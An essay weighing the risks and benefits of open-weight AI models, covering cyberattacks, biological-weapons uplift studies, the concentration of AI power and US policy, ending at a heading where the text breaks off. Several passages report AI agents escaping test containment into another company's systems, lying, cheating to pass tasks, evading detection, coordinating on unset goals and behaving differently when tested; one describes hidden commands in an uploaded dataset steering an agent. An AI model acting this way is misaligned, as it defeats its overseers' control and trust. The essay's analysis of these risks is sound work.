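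The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers used. A typical one might be a forgotten password key or an unprotected connection between two programs, which a patient person could have found. The agents work faster and search more thoroughly than a person, and they cost little, so attackers can look for such mistakes in many systems at once. The agents are also easy to detect, at least for now, and the NCSC believes standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

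This is the strongest evidence that open models contribute to real attacks, but the NCSC doesn't say how many attackers used them and how many used resold access. In the invented example, nobody knows whether the resellers reach 300 criminals or 900. If open models disappeared, some attackers would switch to resellers, though they would pay more and might lose access when the developer noticed. The attack programs, which also matter, would still exist.

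Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, pointed out on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in more than a month since its release. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning such models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But investigators usually can't tell which model an attacker used, because the attacker runs it on its own machines and the victim sees only the commands that arrive. The rise that the NCSC describes began at about the time Z.ai released the weights. That could be a coincidence, since the attack programs were spreading then too.

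Developers of closed models publish counts of misuse, but no equivalent exists for downloaded models. Each developer also sees only its own customers, a limit that Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, notes in Anthropic's reports. The firm adds that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. A rise in reported misuse of Claude could mean that more criminals are using AI, or only that Anthropic is catching more of them.

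### Biological weapons

Making a biological weapon requires more than information. An attacker has to obtain or build a pathogen, grow it, keep it alive and spread it. Much of this depends on equipment, materials and laboratory skills, which people normally learn by working beside someone who already has them.

AI systems have been good at the written part of this work for some time. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems in their own specialities. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. According to the report, it is hard to judge how far physical obstacles still hold novices back.

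Experiments with people have found smaller effects than the written tests might suggest. In a 2024 study, the American research institute RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. The models made no statistically significant difference to how workable the plans were. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

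This result is only mildly reassuring. The two percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a substantial effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial also used models from mid-2025. Most novices in both groups failed, so the trial provides little evidence of how much AI could help someone with a biology degree and a year to work on the problem.

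Little of this research is specifically about open models. The main exception is a test that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI expected outsiders to remove the safeguards, so it trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking. Even these versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology they did slightly better than existing open models on some tests, but OpenAI considered the gain too small to make much difference.

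Testing a model in its most dangerous form before release is much better than testing it with its safeguards on. OpenAI's conclusion also relies partly on marginal risk, which has the weakness already described. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models from other developers, some of whom had done far less testing before release.

Open models have improved a great deal since. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had begun adding special protections against biological misuse to their best models about half a year before that December. So open models probably now have roughly the ability that worried those companies in 2025, without protections that their developers can enforce. General ability is only a rough guide to skill in biology, and the companies may have been too cautious. But if their caution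 was justified, the critics' worry about biology now applies to existing open models as well as future ones.

Researchers can't directly test whether downloadable models make serious misuse more likely, because the experiment would involve helping people to make weapons. They have to combine written tests, harmless laboratory tasks and guesses about how many people would try to make one. The number of people who would try is the hardest of these to study, and it matters most, because an open model that could guide a novice through every step would do no harm unless a novice wanted to make a weapon, though a single one would be enough for terrible harm.

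### Do open models help people find faults?

Advocates reply that openness makes technology safer, as they believe it did for software. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

The record of open-source software is more mixed. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from the memory of web servers. It had been in OpenSSL, a free program that protected much of the web's traffic, for two years. Anyone could have read the faulty lines, but the project had one full-time employee and very little money. A flaw in Log4j, a tool inside a vast number of business programs, lasted from 2013 to 2021. Another in Bash, a program on most Linux machines, lasted 25 years. Open code lets people look for faults, but someone still has to do the looking. (Closed programs have had long-lived flaws too, so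 these cases don't prove that secrecy would have been safer.)

The xz case of 2024 shows how openness can help both attackers and defenders. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful work to xz, a small open-source compression program, until its maintainer trusted them with control. They then hid a back door in it that could have opened many Linux servers to attack. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer from outside the project, noticed that logging in had become about half a second slower. Because he could inspect the code, he found the back door within weeks of its release.

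AI models can now do much of the work of finding software flaws. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. The company wanted publicity for its model, and the flaws still have to be repaired once found, but few volunteers would ever have read that code. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, as reported by Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

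Much of this benefit doesn't require open weights. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a model as good. This arrangement favours defenders more than a general release, which gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day. But the company chooses the partners, and it is likely to include a large bank but may leave out a volunteer who maintains a small program in Nairobi. Z.ai argues that smaller defenders need such tools too, according to Baptista and Chen.

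Raymond's principle also doesn't apply well to models themselves, because people can't read and correct weights as they can code. Open weights help researchers learn how models in general go wrong, as LeCun argued in Geneva, and their findings may make later models safer. Openness does much less to make the released model safer, because anyone who wants a model with its faults can keep using the original version.

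### The Hugging Face intrusion

Advocates' best example of openness helping defenders comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), someone uploaded a dataset containing hidden commands, and one of the company's machines ran them. From there, an AI agent collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's monitoring, which also uses AI, detected the attack.

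The security team had to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the agent had done. It first tried leading closed models, reportedly Claude Opus and Fable, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and the stolen credentials in the logs stayed in-house.

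The company didn't know at the time which model had attacked it. According to the software company Elastic, OpenAI said on July 21 that its own models had caused the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability, for which it had reduced their refusals.

This is good evidence that a defender can need an open model, because closed ones failed a legitimate user in an emergency. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before they need it.

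Advocates sometimes draw a broader conclusion than the case supports. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed developers could verify security teams in advance and give them a version with fewer refusals. In August, OpenAI and its co-signatories moved towards this in an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* reports that they proposed that frontier companies give defenders their most capable response models during major incidents. This would help only if the company responded outside working hours, and it wouldn't meet the need to keep stolen credentials in-house.

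GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face partly because its safeguards were weak. It would analyze attack commands for any user, and CAISI had found that it would also help write them. Once both investigators and criminals have the weights, a developer can't limit the weak safeguards to investigators.

The intrusion isn't evidence that closed models are safe, either. OpenAI's models had no public weights, and they still got out of a test and into another company's systems. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. (Whether developers can keep such models under control is a different problem from misuse, and the next section takes it up.)

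### Repairing software and protecting people

If attackers and defenders get the same model, the outcome depends on which side can use it faster. Defenders have some advantages in software. A company can search its own program for flaws before anyone else sees it, and one fix can protect every user.

The lag between closed and open models adds to these advantages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new open model can find a flaw in a hospital's booking system on the day of its release. The supplier takes 10 days to write a fix and the hospital takes another 50 to install it, so criminals have 60 days to get in. If the supplier had used an equally good closed model five months earlier, the fix would have been in place 90 days before the open model came out. AISI values the lag for this reason, and even four months, the low end of its estimate, is about twice as long as this repair.

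But that time helps only if the supplier uses it to write a fix and the hospital installs it. In March 2017 Microsoft published a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack, but in May the attack still hit more than 200,000 computers and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, points out that AI has made the problem worse by finding flaws faster than people can repair them. Some medical scanners and factory controllers never get fixes. A supplier's fix also won't help with the forgotten keys that the NCSC describes, because the mistake is the user's.

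David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Attackers can run an agent unsupervised, but defenders have to check its work, because an agent changing a hospital's systems could shut down an operating theatre. Martin reported in September that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates and that attacks had not risen to match. By late November attacks had risen too. Defenders might still gain the advantage in the longer run, as old flaws disappear and companies test new code before they ship it, but the transition could be expensive.

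Defending people against a new pathogen takes much longer than updating software. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December, and most of the world waited longer. AI may speed up design further, but trials, manufacturing and vaccination would still take months. Deaths during that time would be irreversible, unlike the loss of hospital files that can be restored from a backup.

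The danger from a released model also fades faster in hacking than in biology. By 2030, many of the software flaws that GLM-5.3 could exploit today will no longer exist. But if an open model could guide a novice to a dangerous pathogen, its advice would work as well in 2030 as today, because people's bodies will hardly have changed. The irreversibility of a release is therefore a much stronger objection for biology than for hacking.

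Advocates can answer that someone trying to make a biological weapon faces more obstacles outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests, laboratories can control who uses their equipment, and governments can watch for outbreaks. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, or if they use none, and they deserve support whatever one thinks of openness. It is uncertain how reassuring they should be, because not every supplier checks its orders and each improvement in AI makes a lack of skill less of a barrier.

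The remaining disagreement is largely about very small probabilities. Suppose a release raises the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people by one in 100,000. That is 100 expected deaths a year, which might outweigh considerable convenience. If the true figure is one in 10 million, the release causes one expected death a year. No experiment can distinguish these cases. Critics think the size of the possible disaster justifies caution anyway, while advocates answer that the same reasoning could justify forbidding almost any technology.

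A reasonable person could accept the risk of more hacking for the benefits of open models and still refuse to accept a small risk of a pandemic. But developers can't release a general model's programming ability without also releasing whatever knowledge of virology the model contains, unless they managed to keep that knowledge out during training.

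## Is it more dangerous to spread control of powerful AI or to concentrate it?

Many safety researchers worry less about people misusing AI than about AI systems that would act against people's interests without being told to, and that nobody could correct or switch off. Such systems would be hardest to stop if they were openly released. But a company or government that kept them to itself could gain enormous power over everyone else, and it might not be able to control them either.

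Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, fears both spreading and concentrating control of powerful AI. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) names three kinds of catastrophe, which are chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI. Restricting powerful models to a few companies makes chaos less likely but adds to those companies' power.

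### When nobody can switch off every copy

Researchers call an AI system aligned if it does what its designers intend. In 2024, Bengio wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody knew how to ensure this for systems smarter than people. In September 2026, he described recent incidents in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together towards goals nobody had set.

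The objection to open release builds on this:

1. Future AI systems may be capable enough to defeat people's attempts to stop them.
2. Some of them may pursue goals that nobody intended, or that a reckless person gave them on purpose.
3. The developer of a closed model can retrain it or switch it off when something goes wrong.
4. Nobody can do this to every copy of a downloaded model, and anyone can retrain a copy that was safe when its developer released it.
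5. So one careless or malicious user could start a disaster that nobody can reverse.

If many people controlled powerful AI, someone would plausibly try to cause a catastrophe with it. In April 2023, as a stunt, someone told a program built on OpenAI's models to destroy humanity. It searched the web for weapons and posted on Twitter. Bengio thinks a small minority of people might welcome rule by machines and deliberately give an AI the goal of preserving itself.

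The number of people running a model also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that anyone who runs a dangerously capable model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of it each year. If three companies run such models, the chance that at least one loses control is about 0.3% a year. If 1,000 groups run them, the chance is about 63%. The groups would probably also be less careful than the companies. But a group with a few rented processors could run far fewer copies than a company with several data centres, so its failure might be much easier to contain.

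Closed models are easier to recall than open ones. In June, Anthropic switched off two models for every customer, which it could do only because it still controlled them. If a closed model escaped from a test, as an OpenAI model did in July, and copied its weights to other machines, it would be as hard to recall as an open model that people had already downloaded.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post of February 2026, adds that a company's success with its own systems would not solve the problem, because people all over the world would still run open models, many of them with no comparable defences.

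### Bostrom's control problem and political problem

In an early analysis of openness, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates the control problem (how to make AI do what its designers intend) from the political problem (how to ensure that the people AI empowers use it for the common good). He argues that openness tends to make the control problem harder and has mixed effects on the political problem.

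His main concern is racing. If everyone has the same code and ideas, more developers will be close to the frontier, and the leader can't slow down without being overtaken. He imagines a team that has built an extremely capable system and needs another six months to make it safe. If a less careful rival is only a month behind, the team either skips the work or gives up its lead. A close race also rules out safety measures that reduce performance. A safe system might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and a developer could accept that only if it were far ahead.

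Bostrom was writing mostly about publishing code and research, and releasing weights gives rivals less. They can run and adapt the model, but they still need the developer's methods and computers to train a better one. Closed developers are also a bigger obstacle to a pause today than open models are. If Anthropic stopped work for six months, OpenAI or Google would probably overtake it before any open developer did.

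Bostrom grants that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI began with this aim, and Elon Musk, one of its founders, wanted to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". But if everyone has the same software, influence depends on who owns the hardware, so power after advanced AI arrives would follow the wealth and power people had before. Bostrom thought this might be better than power going to whichever laboratory made a lucky discovery. However, if only one idea were missing, openness could let a very small group find it and win the race to advanced AI. Training is now so expensive that hardware seems a likelier constraint than ideas, so openness would mostly favour rich countries and companies.

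Bostrom also worries about a world with many independent centres of power. Suppose it becomes cheap to engineer a microbe that devastates the environment but stays expensive to protect against it. Somebody would eventually release one, whether by accident, in a war or for blackmail, and the risk grows as more people have the technology. He therefore sees advantages in what he calls a "singleton", a world order able to solve global coordination problems. A singleton could be a dictatorship or an arrangement that many people shape together.

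Some advocates of openness hope that many AI systems would keep each other in check, but Bostrom doubts it. He observes that having many humans competing with each other did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. And if the AI systems are copies or slight variations of one template, they may all contain the same flaw.

If the assistants of fifty countries were all built on one Tapestry base model, a dangerous tendency in that model could appear in all fifty at once. Fine-tuning might not remove it, since modest further training has so far changed models' values very little. Using several unrelated base models would reduce this risk, but it would also lose much of the saving that makes a joint model attractive.

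Bostrom favours openness about safety techniques, goals and governance. He thinks outsiders are especially useful for safety work, because developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about performance. Developers might also publish freely while AI is weak and stop before it becomes dangerous. But that policy wouldn't reliably prevent a monopoly, because developers would plan to abandon it at the decisive moment.

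### The danger of a few owners

LeCun thinks restriction is the greater danger. At the VivaTech fair in June 2026, he said the idea that only a few people are fit to control AI showed "a big arrogance and superiority complex", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He also accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal. Anthropic says it supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities, but if the company is right about the dangers, that condition would exclude a growing number of models. LeCun's main fear is that whoever controls people's AI assistants can influence what those people believe and how they vote.

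Concentrated control over force may be an even greater danger. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed in August 1991 partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A government whose weapons and offices ran on obedient AI would need far fewer people to cooperate. If it also used AI to watch its opponents, its rule might be as hard to reverse as the release of a model's weights.

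Bengio shares much of this concern. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had chosen, the Bank of England had to press the company for access on behalf of British banks. *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Bengio objecting that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". In the same interview, he warned that open models might be more dangerous than Mythos because users can remove their safeguards.

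Elizabeth Seger, whose 2023 paper set out the critics' case against releasing highly capable models, also wants AI to be more democratic. In separate work that year, she and her colleagues distinguished four things people mean by this: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing its profits, and sharing decisions about how it is governed. Releasing weights helps with use and development but doesn't by itself give the public a say. Just as Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos Preview, Z.ai alone decided that everybody could use GLM-5.3, including people in countries that had no voice in the decision and may suffer the attacks.

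Open weights also offer only limited protection against a powerful state, and they protect better against control of information than against control by force. A newspaper can use a downloaded model to search leaked documents after a government has ordered suppliers of closed models to refuse, but the model won't stop an army. Governments can download models too, and according to the February forum post, authoritarian ones already use DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance.

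People who worry about AI safety have long disagreed about whether it is more dangerous to spread control of powerful AI or to concentrate it. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, already found the field divided, with many people afraid of letting a few create human-level AI and choose its values. Much of the disagreement today stems from different views on how soon AI will far exceed human ability, whether anyone can align it, and whether closed models' lead over open ones leaves enough time to prepare.

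### How soon will AI far exceed human ability?

LeCun is relaxed about loss of control partly because he thinks today's methods won't produce AI that could escape it. In his UN keynote, as transcribed by Belshaw, he said that language models mostly store knowledge and repeat it at the right time. He made exceptions for coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and said models can invent new things there "a little bit". He expects human-level AI to need a different approach and to take much longer than two or three years. His start-up, AMI Labs, depends on his being right that a different approach is needed.

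Part of this account is hard to reconcile with test results, because models have also done well outside coding and mathematics. For example, o3 did well on practical virology, and GPT-6 Astra did well on scientific research tasks.

LeCun's distinction between checkable work and everything else still has some support. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between models' performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. LeCun can also point out that nobody has a robot that can do housework.

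Robots may not matter much, though. Bengio argues that an AI could become dangerous without matching every human ability. If one system could do AI research as well as the best people, its developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies nonstop, and these might improve the next system very quickly. AI research is largely coding, mathematics and experiments with measurable scores, so LeCun's exceptions cover much of it. Choosing which experiments are worth running is a more open-ended skill, and the rejected papers suggest that agents don't have it yet.

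Forecasting can't settle this question. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports that Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks open-weight models could pose this danger within a year, mainly because people could use them to make biological weapons. AI wouldn't have to surpass people at everything to pose that danger.

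Even if LeCun's forecast is right, Project Tapestry's members would be wise to agree now on what would make them withhold a model. He rules out human-level AI within two or three years, and the consortium won't attempt a frontier-scale model before summer 2027. But if human-level AI arrived in 2031, which his forecast allows, the consortium might by then be releasing its third or fourth large model.

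### Can anyone align such systems?

Bengio believes the problem has a solution, and his non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build advanced AI that is trustworthy by design. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments gave it 300 million Canadian dollars, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). 80000_Hours (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, quotes him saying that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" is unacceptable to him.

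Solving alignment would not make open release safe unless the alignment also survived further training by anyone who downloads the model. Users can train away today's safeguards, and if they could do the same to alignment, it would not protect anyone from the people who removed it.

Success in making AI obedient would also make concentrated control more dangerous, because a perfectly obedient system would be far more useful to a dictator than one that won't obey anyone. Bengio therefore insists that society needs both a technical solution and institutions to stop any person, company or government from abusing such power.

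If alignment proves impossible, neither side has a good answer. A company that kept its weights secret would still be running a system it couldn't control. Bengio says that if the world could coordinate perfectly, it wouldn't need to solve alignment, because everyone could avoid the dangerous experiments. Open models make an agreement to avoid them harder to keep, since more people would have to comply.

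It may also be hard to tell whether anyone has succeeded. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability or tendency could go unnoticed before release. A closed developer can respond if the problem appears later, but an open developer has to find it before release.

### Scott Alexander's case for neutrality

Scott Alexander writes Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular among people who worry about AI. He expects superintelligent AI to be dangerous and doubts that open-weight models can stay legal for long. But in his August 2026 post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues against campaigning for a ban. He adds that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral too.

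Governments hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly, even excessively, once one begins, so his general test is that campaigners should spend their limited influence on early action only where waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late. A takeover by superintelligent AI passes this test, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He thinks misuse by criminals does not, because small disasters would come before large ones.

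**Takeover.** Alexander doesn't think the risk of AI takeover justifies restricting open models, for two reasons. First, nobody currently knows how to align AI, so open developers aren't making a safe situation dangerous. Second, if closed developers do learn to align their systems, they will be about six months ahead of open developers. Their systems could use that time to warn people and prepare defences before an equally capable open model appeared.

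In his first reason, he overlooks the value of being able to correct mistakes. If nobody can align AI reliably, developers will release systems with faults they haven't noticed. They can withdraw a closed model once they find a fault, but they can't withdraw copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

The six-month lead is also less secure than it sounds. Most measurements for 2026 put it between two and seven months, and Alexander's figure is near the top of that range. In Bostrom's example, a leading developer needs six months just to make its own system safe. If it spends its whole lead on that, it has no time left to prepare everyone else. Bengio notes that laws and treaties take years, if not decades.

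Alexander would presumably answer that aligned AI could work much faster than a legislature. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, takes this view further. In an exchange that the February forum post quotes, he suggests that a minor laboratory might release a dangerous model in 2028, but that an "army of superintelligences" could by then find and stop any terrorists who used it. The post objects that this would require surveillance of nearly everyone who runs an open model, that no country could impose such surveillance worldwide on its own, and that the dangerous models may arrive before the protective superintelligences do.

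The objection is serious for defenders of openness. In Kokotajlo's account, open models are harmless because somebody else uses a far stronger closed system to watch the people who use them. People who want open models as a check on power would instead see one government or company hold more power than ever.

Alexander expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage by hacking with open models, after which governments will panic and ban them. The autumn's attacks were a limited test of this prediction. Stanford HAI's *Open weight models aren't enough* reports that the US administration was considering whether to extend its scrutiny to Chinese open models, which is far short of panic. In September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, President Trump called warnings about AI "hoaxes". The damage may not have been bad enough yet, but Alexander doesn't specify how bad it has to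 be.

A ban would also fail to remove models already on people's computers. For hacking, this may be tolerable, since old models become less dangerous over time.

Alexander finds biological attacks more frightening, but notes that bioterrorists have mostly been incompetent. The median death toll in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by people other than governments is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. In his example, an anthrax campaign might kill two people instead of one, and governments would then ban everything.

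He also gives what he considers the best counterargument. Attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one while AI is only a modest help. The force of this depends on two rates. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times takes about nine doublings. If attempts happen at random, the chance that none occurs in that period is

chance of no warning = e^(−attempts per year × years)

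The table uses invented rates to show how much the answer varies.

| Time for AI to double attackers' effectiveness | Length of the warning period | No warning, with one attempt every two years | No warning, with four attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 3 years | 22% | Almost 0% |
| One month | 9 months | 69% | 5% |

Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which moves the world towards the right-hand column. This is plausible, since someone who would never have tried an attack alone might try one with an AI's help. But nobody has good estimates of either rate, and Alexander accepts that some risk remains. He adds that hacking alone should get governments' attention.

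The table is also too optimistic, because it counts every attempt as a warning. The median attack kills no one, and doubling its death toll would still give zero. An attack that kills two people might look like an ordinary crime, and investigators would learn that an open model had helped only if they found the attacker's computer or got a confession. If a released model could already guide someone to a pandemic pathogen, a ban after the first small attack would leave that model in circulation.

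The argument is strongest if danger grows gradually from one model to the next, because governments can then stop the release of a really dangerous one. It is much weaker if a single release adds most of the danger.

The sharp contrast between misuse and takeover has a weakness too. Alexander assumes that a takeover would come without warning, but this year's escapes from testing are the kind of early warning he says governments need. These warnings could stop while the danger remains, because more capable systems might be able to hide misbehaviour that today's systems can't.

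His political reasoning is harder to fault. More than a hundred companies have signed the open letter in favour of open models, and campaigners would probably lose a fight for an early ban. He also thinks advocates of openness have a point, because he fears that without open models people may become "corporate serfs" who depend on whatever AI a few companies let them use.

### Several holders, or a public one

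Control could also rest with a handful of competing companies, instead of one owner or everybody. They could at least expose one another's mistakes, and customers could move between them. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suggests that a small, stable group of large developers would also be easier to regulate and hold liable. After the July break-in, for example, Hugging Face had a company to turn to.

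But competing companies also race each other, which was Bostrom's main worry. When they are all in one country, its government can give them all the same order. Holders of powerful AI in several countries would be harder to coerce together, but would also find it harder to agree on a pause.

Bengio prefers public and international control. He wants an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee the most capable models, and treaties like those on nuclear weapons. These treaties would have to include China. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Hinton also joined 400 scientists in October in calling for a global body to contain AI.

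In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio suggests that the models themselves be built by a network of laboratories in several countries, working in the public interest. As in LeCun's plan, countries would develop AI together, but they would no longer have to publish everything. A consortium like Tapestry could adopt this arrangement without losing its purpose. It might release its weaker models to everyone and let members' citizens use the strongest one through public services, and no single member could withdraw that model.

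A country outside the consortium would then be in much the same position as a bank waiting for Mythos. The consortium could fulfill the promise of sovereignty only if membership were open and cheap. Members would also have to protect the weights from spies at every site that held them, because one leak would permanently undo the restriction. A stolen model fits on a few hard drives, so inspectors would have more trouble finding it than uranium or missiles, which are large and hard to copy.

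### Preparing society for models that are already out

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, whether or not people want them to be. They therefore want a range of defences, not just alignment, and call resilience the most neglected. Resilience means an attack or accident does less damage and people recover faster. When hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored power by hand at the substations within hours. A fully automated grid with no manual switches would probably have taken much longer to restore.

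Other measures follow the same pattern. A hospital can keep offline backups and practise working on paper. A bank can require a second person to approve large transfers through a separate channel. Governments can monitor sewage for new pathogens and keep vaccine factories ready.

Resilience also fits Kapoor and colleagues' belief that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on new capabilities. A drug that AI designs in a day, for example, still has to go through clinical trials. Critics such as Bengio can reply that a system acting against people wouldn't ask for approval, so institutions that slow down a useful AI may not slow down a hostile one. Manual switches would help little against a system that could foresee their use and persuade someone to disable them.

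The case for spending on resilience doesn't depend on who is right about that. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* recommends that Europe prepare for misuse of powerful models it doesn't control while reducing its dependence on foreign suppliers. It warns that adopting Chinese open models uncritically would only replace one dependency with another. Poorer countries have the same two needs and much less money. Rich governments that want fewer objections to keeping the strongest models closed could start by paying for the defences of countries that will face the attacks without having had access to the models.

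## Which rules and safeguards lie between free release and a ban?

Paying for poorer countries' defences would limit the harm from models that have already been released. Governments and developers can also act before a release by limiting a developer's supply of chips, testing a model, planning to release it in stages, or keeping dangerous knowledge out of it from the start.

In 2026 the US government considered banning Chinese open models but instead restricted Chinese developers' access to chips and federal customers. Among the technical safeguards, removing dangerous text from the pretraining data has held up best in tests. It will probably work less well for hacking than it does for biology, and no known safeguard can stop a determined group with enough data and money.

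### American policy before Kimi K3

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It wanted the government to collect evidence about the most capable open models, compare that evidence with agreed thresholds, and stay ready to intervene.

The Trump administration was more enthusiastic about open models. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, wrote in August 2025 that America should offer the best open models for others to build on, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). He recalled that a year earlier "policymakers in DC were debating a ban". That debate did take place, but a government agency had just advised against a ban at the time.

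Other officials were uneasy because many of the best open models were Chinese. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several plans from 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, so that Americans would have needed a licence to access their models. The White House weighed an order that would have required American companies hosting Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation stopped these plans.

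By 2026 much of the complaint was about distillation. To distil a closed model, a developer sends it a vast number of questions, often through many accounts, and trains its own model on the answers. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that in April Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill that would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that do this improperly and to consider sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed it unanimously, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

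Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of officials had approved the blacklisting by June, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. On July 8, Cooper (2026) reported in *CNBC* that the administration wanted to restrict American companies' use of Chinese AI.

### The letter of July 24

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about a week later. The model was nearly as good as the best American ones at a much lower price, which worried investors and strengthened the officials who wanted restrictions. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that a White House official also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

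The options officials discussed that month included sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

On July 24, 25 companies and organisations published the open letter on NVIDIA's website. It doesn't mention China or Moonshot. Besides the investments in shared data and tools described earlier, it asks policymakers to do three things:

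- give start-ups and researchers more access to computing;
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models;
- distinguish ordinary distillation, which developers use widely to improve and test models, from unlawful copying, and deal with the latter through targeted legal and commercial measures.

Google and OpenAI did not sign NVIDIA's letter at first, but they signed it that weekend. By August 3, the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, SpaceX and DoorDash.

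Many of the backers had money at stake. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, notes that wider use of open models would increase chip sales. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and many backers wanted to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. OpenAI and Anthropic had interests too. According to the Times, they had pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals on national security grounds while preparing to sell shares to the public. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry".

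### Amodei's answer

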